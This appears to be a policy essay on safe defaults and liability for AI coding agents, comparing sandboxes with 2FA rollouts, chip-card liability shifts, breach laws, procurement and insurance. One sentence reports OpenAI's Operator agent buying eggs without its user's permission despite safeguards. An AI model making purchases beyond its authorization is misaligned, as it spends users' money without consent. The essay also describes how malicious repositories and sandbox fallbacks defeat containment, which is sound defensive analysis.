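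This is the best result of the four cases, but Google published very little to support it. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that the company didn't disclose how many accounts were compromised. Kim's wording suggests that Google compared the same users before and after enrolling, but 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with people who weren't enrolled.

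If Google compared two groups, how it chose them could have affected the result. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) notes that Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably configured. Owners who had kept their recovery details up to date were probably more careful than average, so their accounts might have been safer anyway. But accounts in regular use may be more attractive to thieves.

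Some attackers stopped going after passwords and instead stole the browser files that keep a person logged in. In October 2021, Google described such a campaign against YouTube creators and suggested that wider use of two-step verification might be one reason the method had returned.

### Britain's ban on shared passwords

Many cameras and routers used to ship with one default password for every unit of a model. In 2016 the Mirai malware used a short list of these passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. The devices then knocked major websites offline, while the people who owned them mostly noticed nothing.

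In 2018, the British government published a voluntary code that asked manufacturers to stop shipping devices with the same default password. Too few did, and since April 29, 2024, the law has required each consumer device sold in the UK to have its own password or let the user set one. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

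The law's effect on attacks would be hard to isolate. It covers only new products, so old cameras stay vulnerable until somebody throws them away, and attackers can use devices anywhere in the world. Botnets also exploit software flaws, which a better password doesn't fix. A similar rule had also already taken effect in California in 2020.

### Cursor's workspace-trust check

Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust turned off, although it is on by default in VS Code, the Microsoft editor Cursor is based on. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Workspace Trust asks whether to trust it. Until the developer agrees, the editor runs in a restricted mode that keeps the project from starting programs automatically. This isn't a sandbox, and it does little once the developer has agreed. But without it, Oasis Security warned in *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025), a malicious project could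 run code as soon as somebody opened it in Cursor.

Someone had already raised the complaint on GitHub in November 2023, and a maintainer had answered that users could turn the check on, according to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*. After Oasis published its findings, Cursor promised clearer guidance, but Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reported no sign that the default would change. Cursor's manual page *Agent Security* still describes the check as off by default.

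The reason given there is that restricted mode breaks AI features. Cursor recommends using a basic text editor for untrusted projects. Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of its security page, gives two other reasons: users might confuse "Restricted Mode" with Cursor's "Privacy Mode", and the check is hard to understand because it protects against malicious folders but not malicious extensions. On that page, Cursor invites feedback on whether to change the default.

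The point about AI features is serious. People buy Cursor for the AI, and many presumably open unfamiliar code so the AI can explain it. If the check switched off the AI, nearly everyone would click "trust" at once and be no safer. The possible confusion of names is a much weaker reason, since Cursor could rename one of the modes.

Attacks on VS Code users also suggest that the check is less useful than it sounds. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes attackers linked to North Korea who sent developers malicious projects, often as part of a supposed job application. VS Code asked the victims whether they trusted the author, and they said yes. Techzine reported that the dialog box visually favors continuing. When people complained, a member of the VS Code team replied that "it's really on the user to not dismiss the giant modal security warning",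 according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026).

The same person announced a better solution, which was to stop VS Code from running a project's automatic tasks by default, as Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) records. This removes one common route for an attack, even after a developer has trusted the folder, without restricting the AI. Oasis had recommended the same setting to Cursor users four months earlier.

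Cursor's argument reasonably defends leaving one clumsy check off, but it doesn't justify leaving automatic tasks on. Cursor regularly merges Microsoft's changes into its own product, so it may have inherited the safer setting.

Zed avoided the conflict another way. In December 2025 it began opening new projects in a restricted mode that ignores the project's own settings and doesn't start the add-on programs they list. Swanson doesn't list the editor's AI among the features this mode disables. Users who find the check annoying can trust every project through a settings file. If they later remove that setting, Zed stops trusting the projects it had trusted automatically.

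### What makes a safe default last

A default protects only the people who keep it. Suppose a sandbox interferes with a user's work n times a year, and each time it takes e minutes to make an exception. The user could instead spend s minutes switching the sandbox off for good, and would then lose protection that they value at b minutes a year. In the first year, the user does better to keep the sandbox when

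n · e < s + b

In Herley's example, perfect protection was worth six minutes a year to the average user, which gives a rough idea of b. Suppose the sandbox causes eight problems that take 15 minutes each, and switching it off takes one minute. By keeping it, the user would spend two hours to save seven minutes (six from the protection and one from not having to switch it off), so they will soon switch it off. If the vendor gets this down to four problems at one minute each, the user spends only four minutes and keeps the sandbox on.

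Losses to strangers don't appear in b, so a default can fail this test even when it would be well worth keeping for everyone together. There are three things a vendor can do about it:

- **Break fewer workflows.** This lowers n. XP's firewall did well here because home users rarely needed incoming connections. A user who never has a problem never thinks about the setting at all.
- **Offer exceptions that are both quick and narrow.** Quick exceptions lower e. Narrow ones matter for a different reason, since an exception that gives a command full access keeps the sandbox on in name only.
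- **Make sure the off switch isn't the easiest fix.** This raises s. Microsoft did it for macros by removing the button.

Microsoft could raise s more freely than coding-agent vendors can. Few companies would abandon Office over macros, but many developers already use a second coding agent and could easily switch. These vendors should therefore rely mainly on lowering n and e. They can also make turning off the sandbox apply to only one command or session, so that the default returns automatically.

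Workspace Trust does badly on all three counts in Cursor. It interferes with every new folder, users can make an exception only by trusting everything in the folder, and the quickest fix is to click "trust".

### Files, network and credentials

A vendor doesn't have to make every part of a sandbox the default at once.

**Limits on writing files** are the easiest to justify. Most commands write inside the project folder, and the exceptions usually need only one other folder, such as a package manager's download cache. Prasakis made SideKernel open the current folder automatically. The agent can request a file from elsewhere, but it receives the file only after the user approves the request outside the sandbox.

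Limits on reading are harder because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered across the disk. VS Code used to block an agent's file tools from reading outside the project. Since January 2026 it has prompted the user, who can approve a folder for the rest of the session. Approving a folder is reasonably quick and grants only narrow access, but it would be tiresome if an ordinary build needed fifty folders. A better default for commands is to allow most reading and block the places where people keep keys.

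**Limits on the network** interfere with work more often, because developers download packages, query databases and test web servers on their own machines. Keeping test servers reachable is mostly an engineering problem. SideKernel detects a test server and makes it reachable automatically, while three of the rival products that Prasakis tested require the developer to name the connection before the sandbox starts.

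Outgoing connections need a list of approved addresses. An experimental sandbox that Microsoft added to VS Code in January 2026 blocks every address until the user allows some. That is fine for people who choose to turn it on, but it would be a poor default for everyone. A default list should include the common package registries, though an attacker could still exploit even those to some extent.

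Exceptions also have to be easy to make while the agent is working. Docker Sandboxes, an add-on product, shows which addresses the sandbox has contacted and lets the user allow or block each one. SideKernel has only a switch for the whole internet, so a user who needs one blocked download has to allow all internet access. Prasakis lists finer control as future work.

Codex has kept its commands off the network by default, so a strict limit doesn't necessarily drive users away. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users keep the limit on unless the company publishes that number.

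**Limits on credentials**, such as blocking the agent from reading cloud keys, are quickly noticed by developers who deploy software every day but not by those who never access the company's servers from a laptop. A general exception would be dangerous, because malware can usually read any key that another command in the same sandbox can read.

The best exceptions let the agent use a key without seeing it. SideKernel does this only for Claude's own login, after the user enters a Mac password once. Of the products Prasakis tested, only Docker Sandboxes had a built-in store for other secrets. GitHub's separate settings for git and GitHub credentials also help, because a developer who needs one doesn't have to expose both.

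Services handle logins differently, so a vendor has to build these exceptions more or less one at a time. This is expensive, but the vendor can spread the fixed cost over all its users. It could start with the few services that most of them use.

Prasakis' comparison suggests that this sort of work helps. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of whether a product had a built-in way to do an ordinary task, while the other three passed 12. Prasakis wrote the tests and built one of the two top scorers, and a built-in feature can still be annoying to use. Even so, products built on similar virtual machines differed widely in how many everyday tasks they supported, so a good part of the friction comes from unfinished engineering.

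### Who would have to act

The vendor sets the default but may have little incentive to choose a safe one. In the Microsoft and Google cases, the victims were largely the company's own customers, and both companies eventually acted without a law, though criminals had used macros for more than two decades before Microsoft removed the button. Mirai mainly harmed people who weren't the camera makers' customers, and the British government had to legislate. Four cases can't prove much, but they fit the theory that vendors are slower to prevent losses that fall on outsiders.

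Outside researchers can help, though vendors respond differently to their reports. After the security company Mindgard reported flaws in Zed, Zed changed its default. Mindgard also reported that Cursor could run a malicious program from a project folder on Windows. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* said the report fell outside its bounty program because customers share responsibility for what they open. Cursor apologized for its slow reply and pointed worried customers to Workspace Trust, a check that is off by default. In August 2026 it fixed the flaw in the editor itself, so users only had to install the update.

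Employers can impose a setting on their staff, and some vendors encourage this. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* advises administrators to enforce Workspace Trust but reserve restricted mode for truly untrusted code.

Microsoft has unusual influence because other companies build on VS Code. When it chooses a safer default, those companies can inherit the change without doing the engineering themselves. They can also reverse it, as Cursor did with Workspace Trust.

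A government could require coding tools to start with their sandbox on, much as Britain banned shared default passwords on internet-connected devices such as cameras. Inspectors could check this almost as easily as they can compare the passwords on two cameras, but a vendor could comply with a sandbox that lets commands read every key on the disk. The rule would have to name particular limits, such as no writing outside the project and no access to stored keys without the user's permission, and regulators would have to update it as the tools changed.

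## What happened where liability was moved

A government could make vendors pay for some of the damage their agents do and let them work out how to prevent it, instead of writing technical rules for sandboxes. Lawmakers and payment companies have shifted losses between parties before, with mixed results.

### When liability makes people careful

A vendor that must pay for all the harm its agents cause has a reason to spend the right amount on containment. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

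Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little to lose from causing it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did only $30,000.

The same thing happens in the earlier worked example, where the loss was $10 million and the best containment budget was $532,000. A start-up with $3 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it would spend only about $246,000. It would also expect to pay about $346,000 in damages, for a total of $593,000. (Like Shavell's model, this ignores the fact that money spent on care is no longer there to lose.)

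A negligence rule, which makes the start-up liable only if it was careless, gives it a stronger incentive to invest in containment. If spending $532,000 on containment counts as reasonable care, the start-up can do so and owe nothing, which saves it about $60,000. A start-up with less than $2.5 million would still do better to be careless. So a clear standard of care can motivate firms that are too poor to respond properly to ordinary liability, though not the very poorest.

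Liability also weakens when victims can't trace the harm to a vendor. If they identify the vendor in one case in four, the vendor expects to pay a quarter of the damage. Courts could offset this by quadrupling damages in the cases victims win, but they would have to know how often vendors escape liability.

Other victims know whom to blame and still don't sue, because a lawyer would cost more than they could recover. The Hugging Face users who each spent a few minutes replacing their access tokens are an example.

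### Disputed cash withdrawals

If an American bank customer denied making a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to give a refund or show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

The lower spending is surprising, since a firm that bears more of a loss would normally spend more to prevent it. Anderson and Moore blame British bank staff, who became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. American banks had to investigate complaints, which presumably taught them where their systems were failing, so they could spend on the right defenses.

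The comparison is only suggestive, because the countries had different banks and criminals and Anderson gives no amounts. But a vendor that blames every deleted database on user error could easily end up as ignorant of its own failures as the British banks were.

American customers still had some reason to be careful. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, federal rules make a customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing the loss liable for at most $50, and one who takes longer liable for up to $500. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days may have no protection against later losses.

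### The 2015 card liability shift

American payment cards long relied on a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card normally bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit in a shop. Shops had little reason to buy chip terminals, because most of the savings would have gone to the banks.

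In 2011 and 2012, card networks such as Visa announced that from October 1, 2015, a shop would pay for counterfeit card fraud if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank would still pay if both it and the shop had adopted chips or neither had. Gas stations got another five years.

The networks didn't require anyone to switch. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* explains that a business faced no penalty for missing the date but might have to pay for the fraud that followed.

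Shops adopted the terminals fairly quickly. The number of locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 2.3 million by mid-2017 (Visa, 2017) and 3.7 million by June 2019 (Visa, 2019). Even then, about a fifth of storefronts hadn't switched.

Visa reports that between the quarter before the liability shift and early 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at shops that had finished upgrading their terminals. Losses fell by 62% across all shops, which is the better measure because criminals could take counterfeit cards to shops with old terminals.

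Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found a less encouraging trend for debit cards. The table shows counterfeit fraud for every $10,000 that people spent in person:

| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |
| Networks that traditionally require a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |

These figures don't necessarily contradict Visa's, which include credit cards and stop in 2019. Hayashi also had to estimate how much of the spending took place in person. But on the largest networks, the early improvement had disappeared by 2021.

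Hayashi suspects that criminals were copying magnetic stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe. Claude Code has a similar weakness when its sandbox can't start.

Some fraud also moved online, where a thief needs only the card's details. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), Gerdes, Greene and Liu report that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose by $400 million.

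The liability shift probably didn't cause all of the increase in remote fraud, because people were also shopping more online. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that fraud as a share of online spending on the big debit networks rose by less than $2 per $10,000 in the two years after the shift, compared with $2.60 in the two years before. Many other countries had seen a jump when they introduced chips. American criminals may have had less reason to move online because fraud in shops was still fairly easy.

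The shift moved some fraud losses to merchants. Their share of debit card fraud losses rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*. The growth of online shopping also contributed, because merchants generally pay for online fraud too.

### Breach-notification laws

By 2022 every US state required companies to tell people when a breach might have exposed their data. These notices help people trace harm to a breach, and anyone who receives one can watch their accounts, stop using the company or sue. The laws don't by themselves make the company compensate anyone.

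Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission to study these laws, which states passed in different years. They compared the change in each state's reports after its law took effect with changes elsewhere over the same period. This removes permanent differences between states and trends that affected the whole country.

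One study estimated that state data breach notification laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft of the study, which used data from 2002 to 2007, put the reduction at about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

The true effect could be larger. A national retailer that improves its security because of California's law also protects people in states without one, which makes the states look more alike. Notices may also prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have missed. But the true effect could also be smaller, because a state might pass a law alongside other measures against fraud. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question as far from settled.

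### How coding agents compare

The shift in card liability had several advantages over breach-notification laws, which may be why it changed behavior so visibly. The case of coding agents falls somewhere between the two.

| | Card shift | Breach notices | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss easy to count? | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Is there a known remedy? | A chip terminal | No single one | A sandbox, but with no agreed specification |
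| Who can install it? | The shop | The company holding the data | The vendor, though users can switch it off |
| Is there a clear date? | October 1, 2015 | The date of each state's law | A law could set one |
| Can victims recover money without suing? | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |

The loss from a fraudulent card payment is an exact amount. The cost of restoring a database that an agent deleted is also fairly easy to establish from invoices and timesheets, but the sales a shop loses in the meantime can be disputed. A leaked password may never be traced to an agent.

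OpenAI, Cursor and Zed have shown that the remedy is feasible by turning on a sandbox by default. Sandboxes don't follow a common technical standard as chip terminals do, so one vendor's may block the network while another's may not. A law that shifted liability would therefore have to define what counts as a sandbox.

A handful of vendors could protect most developers with a software update, while millions of shops had to buy equipment. The notice period could therefore be much shorter than the three or four years that shops got, except perhaps for Windows.

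The comparison between payment cards and coding agents is weakest on settling claims. A card network already has a relationship with both the bank and the shop, and can take money from one and give it to the other. No intermediary can do that between a vendor and a stranger whose data an agent deleted.

### A rule for default sandboxes

A law could copy the card shift by charging vendors only for losses that a decent sandbox would have prevented. For example:

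1. The law applies to any company that earns money from a coding agent running on customers' computers. It takes effect 18 months after it passes, and contracts can't override it.
2. It describes a reference sandbox that stops an agent from writing outside the project, reading stored keys without permission or contacting unapproved addresses.
3. If an agent causes a loss that this sandbox would have blocked, the vendor pays the victim, whether or not the victim is a customer.
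4. The vendor pays for restoring data, replacing keys and notifying people, up to $1 million per incident. It doesn't pay for lost sales, or for a customer's loss that the customer's own routine backup would have prevented.
5. A vendor owes nothing under this law if its tool has an equivalent sandbox on by default, refuses to run commands when the sandbox can't start, and receives fixes for reported flaws within 90 days. This exemption is the safe harbor.

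In the earlier example of the online shop's deleted database, if the vendor had left its sandbox off, the shop could now recover the $100,000 it spent on reconstruction, but not the $400,000 in lost sales.

If the tool kept no log of the agent's commands, an expert could not test them in the reference sandbox, and the court could presume that the sandbox would have blocked them. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a similar presumption against developers whose agents depart from best practice.

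OpenAI would need to change Codex to qualify for the safe harbor, because commands in its sandbox can read stored keys by default. Anthropic would have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, protect keys, and stop the tool from running commands unprotected when the sandbox fails.

### Effects on price, users and small vendors

Suppose a vendor has a million users, one in 500 of them has an accident covered by the law each year, and the average loss is $5,000. Without a sandbox, the vendor would owe $10 million a year, or $10 per user. If building and supporting a sandbox costs $4 million a year, the vendor saves $6 per user by providing one. Neither cost would raise the price of a $20-a-month subscription by more than about 4%.

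The sandbox is worthwhile overall only if it costs each user less than $6 a year in lost time. For a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour, that is six minutes, plus whatever time the sandbox saves on approval prompts. The law wouldn't require a sandbox, just as it didn't require the card terminals, so a vendor whose customers strongly dislike sandboxes could leave it off, pay the claims and charge $10 more.

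Users who switched off a qualifying sandbox would bear their own losses, and their employers might have to compensate outsiders under ordinary law. The new law would need its own rule for dividing blame when the sandbox was off from the start. Haykel notes that in four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing. Another 33 states deny recovery to victims whose share of the blame reaches about half. A vendor could use these rules to avoid paying by pointing out that the developer gave the agent a vague request. Reducing the payment in proportion to the user's fault would be fairer.

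Open-source projects need an exception, because volunteers who give away an agent earn nothing to pay claims with. But exempting all free software would be far too broad, because it would include tools like Codex, whose code is open but which runs on a model OpenAI makes money from. The law should exempt people who earn nothing from the tool. Companies should be liable if they give a tool away to sell something else, or if they build a paid product on a volunteer's code.

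Small vendors might sensibly choose to pay claims. One with 2,000 users would expect four accidents a year, costing $20,000 in total, which is probably less than the cost of developing a sandbox. They could also reuse the openly available sandbox code from Anthropic or Microsoft. But a single $1 million claim could bankrupt a small vendor and leave the victim with nothing. The safe harbor helps here, as the negligence rule did in Shavell's model, because a vendor that meets the standard escapes the whole claim.

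### Objections to the safe harbor

A vendor could meet the standard with an irritating sandbox and a prominent off switch. Most users would disable the sandbox, the vendor would owe nothing, and outsiders would be little better off. Legislators could make the safe harbor depend on use as well, for instance by requiring the sandbox to be on in 80% of sessions, which would give vendors a reason to make it less irritating. Sessions inside virtual machines would have to count too, because otherwise the rule could penalize vendors whose customers already work in them.

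The safe harbor also gives vendors no reason to do better than the standard. Criminals adapted to chip cards, and attackers would look for whatever the reference sandbox allows, such as add-on programs that run outside it, so someone would have to keep the specification up to date. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers sometimes escape paying. That is a reason to keep ordinary negligence claims available alongside the new law.

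Two proposals from 2025 would have gone further in protecting developers. California's SB 813 offered developers certified by private organizations a defense against some injury and property claims. The federal RISE Act offered developers who published detailed documentation immunity for AI errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, used the system.

Haykel doubts that the science is mature enough to justify immunity, and worries that private certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient and that an audit could become obsolete within months. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs without its user's permission, despite safeguards against such purchases.

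These criticisms are weaker against the default-sandbox rule. Its safe harbor removes only the new liability, so a vendor that qualifies remains as exposed to existing claims as it is today. Courts would also check a few specific limits rather than decide whether an AI system is safe in general.

The best argument against the rule is that nobody knows how common these losses are. If one user in 50,000 had a $5,000 accident each year, the expected annual loss would be ten cents per user, and even a cheap sandbox might not be worth the inconvenience. Legislators could first require vendors to report incidents, then decide whether to impose liability.

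The $1 million cap creates the opposite problem, because losses above it still fall on whoever bears them now. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that companies will find it profitable to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. They want liability rules to cover rare, very large losses. A higher cap would cover more of these losses, but few start-ups could pay them.

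### Guarantees and no-fault funds

A government could require vendors to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can produce the right amount of care if insurers can observe what their customers do and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, it may lead firms to take less care, because a fully insured firm doesn't pay for the harm it causes. An insurer can easily check whether a sandbox is on by default, but would struggle to judge how well it works.

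A minimum asset requirement is cruder. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars, but this is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A firm that could afford the $100,000 should be allowed to operate, yet a $2 million asset requirement might exclude it. Such a requirement might also exclude the small vendor with $20,000 a year in expected claims.

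Lawmakers could instead make the model provider pay when a small vendor can't. Shavell favors extending liability to others when they have money at stake and some control over the injurer. A model provider facing that liability might refuse to serve coding tools that lack a default sandbox. But it sees only the requests that reach its model, so it would have to inspect the tool or trust the vendor to have included the sandbox.

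A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Vendors might contribute a fixed amount per user, and people with small losses could claim without hiring a lawyer. The fund could pay someone who knew that a coding agent had caused the damage but not which one. It couldn't help most victims of leaked passwords, though, because they would still need evidence that an agent was involved.

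A flat contribution would also give vendors no reason to contain their agents, since they would pay the same either way. With the numbers above, the fund could charge $10 per user for a tool without a default sandbox and much less for a tool with one. Someone would then have to decide which sandboxes qualified for the discount.

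## Procurement rules and insurance

A government or large company can insist on containment without waiting for a new liability law. It can pay experts to inspect a coding agent, set a minimum standard and refuse to buy any agent that doesn't meet it. Insurers can similarly charge badly protected customers more or refuse to cover them.

### What a large buyer can do

Suppose a thorough test of an agent's sandbox costs $150,000. The web agency in the earlier example pays $9,600 a year for its 20 developers, so it will never commission one. An organization with 50,000 developers on the same plan pays $24 million a year and would pay $3 per developer for the test. If a better sandbox costs $4 million a year to build and support, a vendor that refuses to provide one could lose six times as much in revenue from this customer.

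If the vendor ships one product to everybody, the web agency also gets the better sandbox, without paying for the test or knowing about it. If the vendor instead builds a special edition for the large customer, only that customer gets it.

The buyer must also be prepared to go without the tool, which is hard if the buyer's developers already depend on it. A company has little reason to ask for protections that mainly help people outside it, though a government may.

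### The federal software attestation

In 2020, hackers got into several US agencies through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on the security of software the government buys. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to collect an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier follows certain secure development practices. The government released a standard form for the attestation in March 2024.

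Suppliers assessed themselves, but under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe triple damages. Signing an assessment was therefore riskier for a careless vendor than for a careful one.

In January 2025, Biden ordered officials to start adding attestation to federal purchasing rules, but President Trump dropped that plan in June. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the attestation form. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB rescinded the attestation requirement on January 23, 2026, saying it had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now sets its own rules.

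There is no good public evidence that attestation made any product safer. The standard form was mandatory for less than two years, and nobody seems to have compared suppliers before and after. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner says the requirement wasn't especially burdensome because any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet it already. This is a useful admission from the industry that had to comply, since Lipner runs SAFECode, a software industry group. It also implies that the form changed little at companies with mature programs. Weaker companies may have improved their security in response, or they may have signed the form without improving.

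The form would have done little for containment anyway, because it covered how a vendor develops software rather than what the software does. A vendor could protect its build servers, check its code for known flaws, sign the form truthfully and still ship a coding agent with the sandbox off.

Lipner mainly regrets the loss of a single standard, which let vendors satisfy the whole government with one set of practices and meant agencies didn't need their own experts to write requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) also predicts that the new approach will create uncertainty for sellers. For coding agents, two dozen agencies with slightly different definitions of a sandbox would have less influence than if they shared one definition.

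### FedRAMP's expensive inspections

Under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, an independent assessor tests each service, the government decides whether to authorize it, and other agencies can reuse the results. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 300 authorized services in April 2023. The 24 major agencies it examined had used authorizations 1,478 times, or about five times per service.

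Eight providers estimated that authorization had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, with an average of about $1.55 million. Four of them left out labor and contractor costs. A small coding-tool vendor with 2,000 users paying $20 a month earns $480,000 a year, so the average authorization would cost more than three years of its revenue.

FedRAMP review can also be slow. One provider waited several months for the reviewing board to answer requests for an update. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that a change in the program had left companies that were partway through the process unable to tell when it would end. In 2025, the government announced an overhaul, FedRAMP 20x, meant to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks, so newer applicants may find the process easier.

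Most providers without an existing government customer also had to find an agency to sponsor them, and some agencies wanted to use a service but not to pay for reviewing it. The sponsor pays for the review while other agencies share the benefit, so each would rather another agency went first.

| | Software attestation | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the vendor? | The vendor itself | An independent assessor and the government |
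| What does it cost the vendor? | Little, if its security program is mature | $300,000 to $3.7 million in GAO's sample |
| Did vendors change their products? | No good evidence | Yes, but sometimes only for federal customers |
| Is it still required? | No, though an agency can ask for it | Yes, for cloud services |

FedRAMP did at least change products. Eight providers told GAO they had made costly changes to comply, and two of those changes involved encryption. But four said they had to duplicate some functions in a separate federal version, so their non-federal customers may have gained little. GAO's sample was small, and GAO didn't measure whether authorized services suffered fewer breaches.

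The government also didn't always refuse to buy. Nine agencies admitted to using unauthorized cloud services, although OMB requires authorization.

Procurement rules would miss much of the risk from coding agents even if they were perfectly enforced. FedRAMP approves cloud services, so buyers may learn little about the sandbox on a developer's laptop from an authorization that covers the servers behind the agent.

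### What an employer can require

Private buyers have reason to demand some control, and a vendor that wants their business has to offer it. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of organizations named security and risk as a barrier to wider use of AI agents, the most common answer.

For Copilot, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists the options, and an employer who wants a firm boundary needs at least three of them:

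- One turns the sandbox on, so that developers can't disable it in their own settings.
- Another stops Copilot from working at all if the sandbox can't start.
- A third stops developers from running a command outside the sandbox or switching it off for the rest of a session.

An employer who sets only the first setting may think the sandbox is mandatory, even though a developer can still turn it off from a prompt. Other settings can block access to particular folders.

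Copilot can limit commands to a list of approved addresses, but the employer has to install that list on each machine and can't send it from GitHub's server. According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, a policy distributed as a file has no effect on a machine that never receives the file.

Codex offers similar controls. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that users can't override, including which sandbox modes they may choose, which files Codex may not read and which addresses it may contact. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it required its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, approved some internet addresses in advance, blocked others and made Codex ask about unfamiliar ones. A customer could reasonably ask for the same controls.

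As of May 2026, Codex ran without an employer's online policy if it had no valid saved copy and couldn't download one, and the employer might not notice. Copilot has an optional setting that restricts the tool until it gets a fresh policy. A cautious Codex customer would install the policy on each computer instead of relying on the download.

### Whether everyone else benefits

Individual developers get the sandbox that large customers helped to pay for, but not the policy that keeps it on. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, a developer can turn on Copilot's sandbox for every future command-line session with one instruction. The sandbox then blocks access to most of the home folder and gives commands placeholders instead of the developer's real GitHub credentials. This protects stored keys better than the default sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code do. But Copilot's sandbox allows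 outgoing internet connections by default.

Anthropic likewise reserves its online policy console for Claude Code to Team and Enterprise customers, but anyone with administrator rights can put a policy file on a computer. An open-source maintainer could use one to keep the sandbox on in every project. Probably very few do, since the instructions are written for corporate IT departments.

A company or foundation could distribute a preconfigured, sandboxed coding agent to the maintainers it depends on. Gore built one such agent, SHarD, which has a sandbox and two other safeguards and can be installed with a single command. It matched the best-protected commercial agent on 23 tests. These tests only checked that each safeguard worked at all, so they don't show how SHarD would perform against a determined attacker.

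Large customers may help individual developers mainly by complaining about what the sandbox breaks. When a company requires 50,000 developers to keep a sandbox on, the vendor hears about every tool that stops working and has to fix the worst problems or risk losing the contract. All users get those fixes, and a sandbox that breaks fewer tools is easier to turn on by default.

### Insurers and multi-factor authentication

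An insurer that pays for a customer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can refuse to cover careless customers, charge them a higher premium, or offer discounts for safeguards. If the policy covers claims by outsiders, the insurer also has some reason to prevent harm to them.

But an insurer will only ask a small customer about its sandbox on a form. It won't send anyone to test the sandbox, because the potential savings are too small to justify much of an inspector's time. In the earlier illustration, one developer in 500 had a $5,000 accident each year, so the web agency, with 20 developers, would expect to lose $200 a year. If a sandbox prevented 80% of those losses, it would justify an annual discount of at most $160.

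Insurers took this approach with multi-factor authentication. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many made it a condition of cyber cover, which gave companies that needed insurance a strong reason to adopt it.

The effect on losses is less clear. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported that organizations using multi-factor authentication everywhere it mattered were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Careful companies tend to take other precautions too, so multi-factor authentication may not explain the whole difference. The figure also doesn't measure how many companies adopted it because an insurer asked.

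Some companies have given wrong answers on insurance applications. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy, alleging that its customer, an electronics manufacturer, had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only on a firewall. Travelers discovered this after a ransomware attack, and the customer agreed to give up the policy. The risk of losing cover gives companies a reason to answer honestly, but in this case the insurer checked too late to prevent the attack.

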